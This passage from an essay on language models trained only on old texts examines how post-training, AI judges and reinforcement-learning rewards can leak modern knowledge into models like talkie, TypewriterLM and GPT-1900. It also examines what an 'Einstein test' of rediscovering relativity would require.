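A newly pretrained model only continues documents. It needs post-training to answer questions, and most post-training data is modern. Levine and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by starting with old books that have a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, and turning them into pairs of requests and answers.

Levine and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to a range of requests, and trained talkie to produce more of the kind Claude preferred. On a separate set of requests, Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this kind of feedback inevitably makes a model's behavior anachronistic. After such feedback, the earlier version with 7 billion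 parameters answered in the style of an internet list.

A judge probably passes on habits more easily than facts, because it can only choose among answers the model already writes. If one answer in 50 is a list and the judge scores lists higher, training can make lists common. But the judge can't reward mentions of the transistor if no answer contains one. Ways of reasoning may spread as lists do. A model that occasionally checks its sums or considers an objection can learn to do so every time without meeting any later facts. In the notation used earlier, this would raise S while K stayed at 0. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie followed instructions but not how well it reasoned, so this remains a likely risk rather than a finding.

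Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM's answers by restricting the vocabulary of the example answers in its post-training data. Each example answer comes from a passage published by 1913, and a program rejects it unless every word is either in the passage or on a short list of words such as "the" and "this". For the passage "Warm the milk, add the rennet, and let it stand until the curd forms", the program would accept "Let the milk stand until the curd forms" but reject any answer containing "enzyme".

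The rule blocks most later facts, because they usually need later names, but it is much less effective against later methods. "Reckon every way the remaining rounds may fall, and give each man his share of those he wins" states Pascal and Fermat's later solution to the interrupted game using only words that a reader of 1600 would know. The rule also doesn't remove modern judgment. Claude Opus wrote the requests for a first set of 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. The historical model wrote the requests for a second set of 287,860 itself, but another language model decided which request-answer pairs to keep.

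Even so, the strict rule seems to have reduced performance only slightly. On a standard instruction-following test with prompts suited to the period, the TypewriterLM trained on the larger set did not differ significantly from talkie on three of four measures, although talkie is almost twice its size and received feedback from Claude. The version trained on the smaller set did worse on all four. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show exactly what the feedback contributed.

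Post-training also changes how much of a model's knowledge shows up in its answers. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie correctly recalled 2.9 percent of past events before post-training and 34.5 percent afterward. The first score was probably low because a model that only continues documents often doesn't treat a question as something to answer. Leaks also became more visible, as the more lenient score for later events rose from 0.3 to 0.9 percent. But the same training lowered talkie's score on Chronologic's questions about knowledge and inference from 44.0 to 25.1, because that test depends on the probability of an authentic answer, not on what the model says in conversation. A developer who tests for leaks before post-training, or by only one of these measures, may therefore misjudge them.

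### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of whether skill can restore missing knowledge. At an AI conference in New Delhi, he suggested giving a model everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*El test de Einstein*, El País, 2026). He predicts that a system will pass within a decade.

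The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the principle at the center of Zahavy's argument about general relativity, and he returned to it in 1911, so a complete collection of texts up to that year would contain it. A model that passed would have shown remarkable skill by finding the right mathematics and avoiding the error that delayed Einstein by two years. But it would have started with the principle, which is the most important hint. With a 1906 cutoff, the model would have to find the principle as well.

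Luo and colleagues point out that the test also requires much cleaner data than any of these projects has achieved. For example, Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society began in 1827 and published an English explanation of Einstein's new theory in 1916. A filter that dates every issue of a journal by the journal's first year would leave that explanation in the training data.

Hla's GPT-1900 is an early attempt at something similar, with a cutoff before both relativity and quantum theory. Hla describes how he built it on the page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, by mhla. He trained the model on 22 billion tokens of old text, then on physics texts, then on example physics questions and answers. Finally he used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The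 prompts describe observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, and the model has to reason about why that physics fails.

One of these observations is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Red light may release no electrons however bright it is, while faint violet light releases some at once. If light were purely a wave, a bright enough red lamp should work as well as a violet one. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets, and that a packet of violet light carries more energy than a packet of red.

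This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test. He calls it an earlier milestone and recommends a later version as the best. He also warns that users should expect it to do well only on physics, and that they may have to adjust the temperature. The score is probably somewhat inflated, because he chose the point in training where it was highest. A user who tries several temperatures and keeps the best answer is selecting in the same way, and is using knowledge of modern physics to do it.

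The prompts reveal a lot by singling out important observations. A physicist in 1900 knew of thousands of observations, and nobody had identified the few that would overturn existing theories. Telling the model that a particular result contradicts its physics is like shortening the list of hypotheses in the search example, even though the prompt contains only an observation.

The scoring can give away more if it favors answers that agree with modern physics, because the model then learns something from each score about what physicists later found. Hla saved this version after 385 training steps. Even at one bit of guidance per step, the model would have received about 24 times the 16 bits in the search example's hint, though much of the guidance would be repeated. The old texts may also have contained the right idea already. Newton had thought of light as a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century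 books discussed this theory at length, mostly to reject it. A model trained on those books might sometimes propose particles of light, and a judge with hindsight would reward the idea.

Some of the pretraining text may also have been too recent. Hla says in the description of a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard 22-billion-token base model includes some data from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 apparently started from that base. A few later pages, which would matter little for general history, could matter a great deal for this test because Max Planck announced in December 1900 that hot objects appear to give off energy in fixed amounts.

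Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, which has the same number of parameters as GPT-1900 and a cutoff five years later. Its training text includes Planck's early work but should contain nothing about special relativity. If GPT-1905 does better than GPT-1900, the cause could be the five extra years of physics or the larger amount of text, since GPT-1905 was trained on about 40 billion tokens, nearly twice as many. For a fair comparison, both models would have to be trained on the same amount of text.

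A further experiment could show how much of a rediscovery comes from the model and how much from the judge. Researchers could train two copies of the stricter model on the same observations, rewarding one for answers that agree with modern physics and the other for answers that agree with a plausible theory that turned out to be false. If the second copy reaches the false theory as readily as the first reaches the correct one, the discovery came from the judge. If the second copy keeps returning to the correct explanation despite its rewards, much of the discovery must have come from the model's own reasoning.
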